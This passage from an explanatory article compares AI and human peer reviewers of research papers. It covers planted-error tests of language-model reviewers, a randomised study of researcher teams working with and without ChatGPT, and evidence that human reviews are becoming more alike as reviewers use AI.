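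Studies with better-informed judges have mixed results. Li describes one by Lemberger and colleagues in which authors preferred human reviews on everything except clarity and politeness. At the AI conference AAAI-26, which provided an AI review for each of 22,977 papers, authors who answered a survey preferred the AI reviews in more categories than they preferred the human ones. Their main complaints were that the AI reviews were weak on the big picture, focused on minor points and were too long. Authors may favour whichever review means less work for them, but that would presumably count against a long AI review.

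King and Worthington cite two other comparisons with conflicting results. On 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. At a cardiology journal, two editors who didn't know which reviews were written by AI rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. None of these comparisons measures the share of errors caught, because a judge can prefer a review that misses the paper's worst mistake.

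### Planted errors in research papers

Planted errors provide a clearer test. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) inserted 145 errors into 55 papers submitted to ICLR, another machine-learning conference. One edit changed a "2.25× speed-up" to 2.5× in the introduction but left the original number in the results. Others reversed a conclusion or misdescribed a figure. Alharbi checked that a reviewer could detect every error from the paper itself.

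Two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, caught 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when also told to check numbers and claims against the results, tables and figures. According to *FLAWS* (2025), Liu and Shah similarly reported in 2023 that models were poor at finding flaws when they reviewed a paper as a whole but did better when told to look for errors.

The two models had different strengths. On papers without figures, Pixtral caught 36% of the contradictory numbers and Qwen only 1%, so adding Qwen to a panel would barely help it catch that kind of error. Neither model caught any of the reversed trends. Giving the models the papers' figures made them catch fewer errors overall. Half of the reviews they wrote without the figures described the figures anyway.

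Alharbi also had Qwen act as an editor, reading each pair of reviews with the full paper before deciding whether to accept it. The editor matched the conference's decision on 60.6% of the pairs, exactly the same rate as a simple rule that accepted any paper with an average score of at least 6. The models' average scores were between 7.0 and 8.1 for every group of papers, including those that people had clearly rejected, so the rule would have accepted nearly every paper, and the editor probably did too.

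The 12% doesn't show that AI reviewers are worse than the BMJ's reviewers, who found around 30% of the major errors. Those errors were flaws in method. Human reviewers never saw Alharbi's altered papers, and they might easily have overlooked a changed number in an introduction. Both models were also old by 2026. On a much more recent test, Claude Opus 5 found 74% of the known serious problems in machine-learning papers, although a model had helped decide which problems counted.

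A newer planted-error test, *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), gives some idea of how much the scoring method matters. For one astrophysics paper, AI judges credited the AI reviewers with catching 34.8% of the errors. One of the researchers rechecked the decisions without seeing the AI judges' verdicts and put the figure at 31.1%. The researcher and the AI judges agreed on 127 of 132 decisions, and in the other five only the AI judges credited a catch. The agreement is good, but it comes from a single paper, and the researcher didn't recheck the AI judges' decisions about false alarms, which were less reliable.

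### Researchers working with ChatGPT

Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, compared people with and without AI on a related task. They randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and gave each team a published social science study with its data and code. The teams had seven hours to reproduce selected results, look for coding errors and suggest further tests.

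Human-only teams could not use AI, while AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT however they liked. AI-led teams had to rely on ChatGPT's guidance and could not read the article, code or data themselves. A coding error counted as major if it could affect the study's claims, for example by changing one of its main variables.

| Team | Reproduced the results | Major errors found per team | Minor errors found per team |
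|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only | 94% | 1.70 | 1.00 |
| AI-assisted | 91% | 0.74 | 1.40 |
| AI-led | 37% | 0.23 | 0.69 |

Human-only teams found significantly more major errors than either of the other groups. The groups did not differ significantly in minor errors or false alarms. Much of the human-only advantage came from teams that used the statistics program Stata, so it may be smaller elsewhere.

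Access to ChatGPT more than halved the number of major errors found, which is surprising because AI-assisted teams could have ignored it. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that people may have left some of the responsibility to the AI, as nurses sometimes leave a check to each other. Everyone received co-authorship regardless of how well their team did, so nobody was directly rewarded for looking harder.

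Teams across all three groups missed an average of 85% of the known errors. The estimated differences between groups imply that even the human-only teams missed roughly 78%.

This experiment tested teams of people working with AI, not teams of AI agents. An AI-led team was a group of people passing material to a chatbot, with no separate agents to write, review and audit the work. The teams used ChatGPT in 2024, mainly GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Current agents can run code and search files for hours by themselves, so they would probably do far better than the AI-led teams. The result for AI-assisted teams may stay valid longer, because a better model could make people even more willing to let it do the checking.

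### Human reviews are becoming more alike

Comparisons with people are also getting harder because reviewers now use AI. Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, measured how often reviewers of the same paper raise the same problems. The overlap between two reviews is

number of problems in both reviews / number of problems in the shorter review

If one review raises six problems, another raises nine, and two problems appear in both, the overlap is 2/6, or 33%. At ICLR, the average overlap rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for the 2027 one. The number of problems raised per review hardly changed, but the number of new problems a third reviewer added fell from 6.12 to 5.46. Overlap also rose at two other machine-learning conferences and at the F1000 and PLOS journals.

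Gusev used a detector to flag reviews that a language model had probably written or edited. In the two most recent years of ICLR, two flagged reviews of a paper overlapped 4.5 percentage points more than two unflagged reviews of the same paper. Using a model to reword older human reviews without changing their content raised overlap by less than one percentage point, so shared writing style can't explain the whole difference.

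Unflagged reviews also became more alike, with their overlap rising from 10.8% to 14.5%. Some reviewers may have used AI without leaving detectable traces, for example by asking a model for a paper's weaknesses and then writing the review themselves. The increase could also have causes unrelated to AI. A language model extracted and matched all the criticisms, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but an increase also appeared with three other models.

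It is hard to say how much of the increase AI caused. Gusev cites a randomised trial at the 2026 ICML conference in which allowing reviewers limited use of AI made their reviews 5.5% to 7% longer but barely changed scores or decisions. However, a panel whose reviewers all make the same points can give a paper the same scores as a panel whose reviewers make different ones.

AI reviewers take more than half of their criticisms from papers' appendices, while people have traditionally focused on the first few pages. Ghosh, Saim and Jiang (2026), in *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix*, found that appendix criticisms became much more common in ICLR reviews after the release of current models. According to Gusev's summary of the paper, the share rose from 11.3% for the 2026 conference to 27.6% for 2027.

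If researchers use these recent reviews as their human baseline, they will partly be comparing AI with AI. Agreement between models and "human" reviewers could rise even if neither group caught more errors. Reviews from before 2023 avoid this problem, but they may be in the models' training data. Researchers could run a better test by planting errors in new papers and comparing an AI panel's catch rate and false-alarm rate with those of people who had agreed to work without AI.
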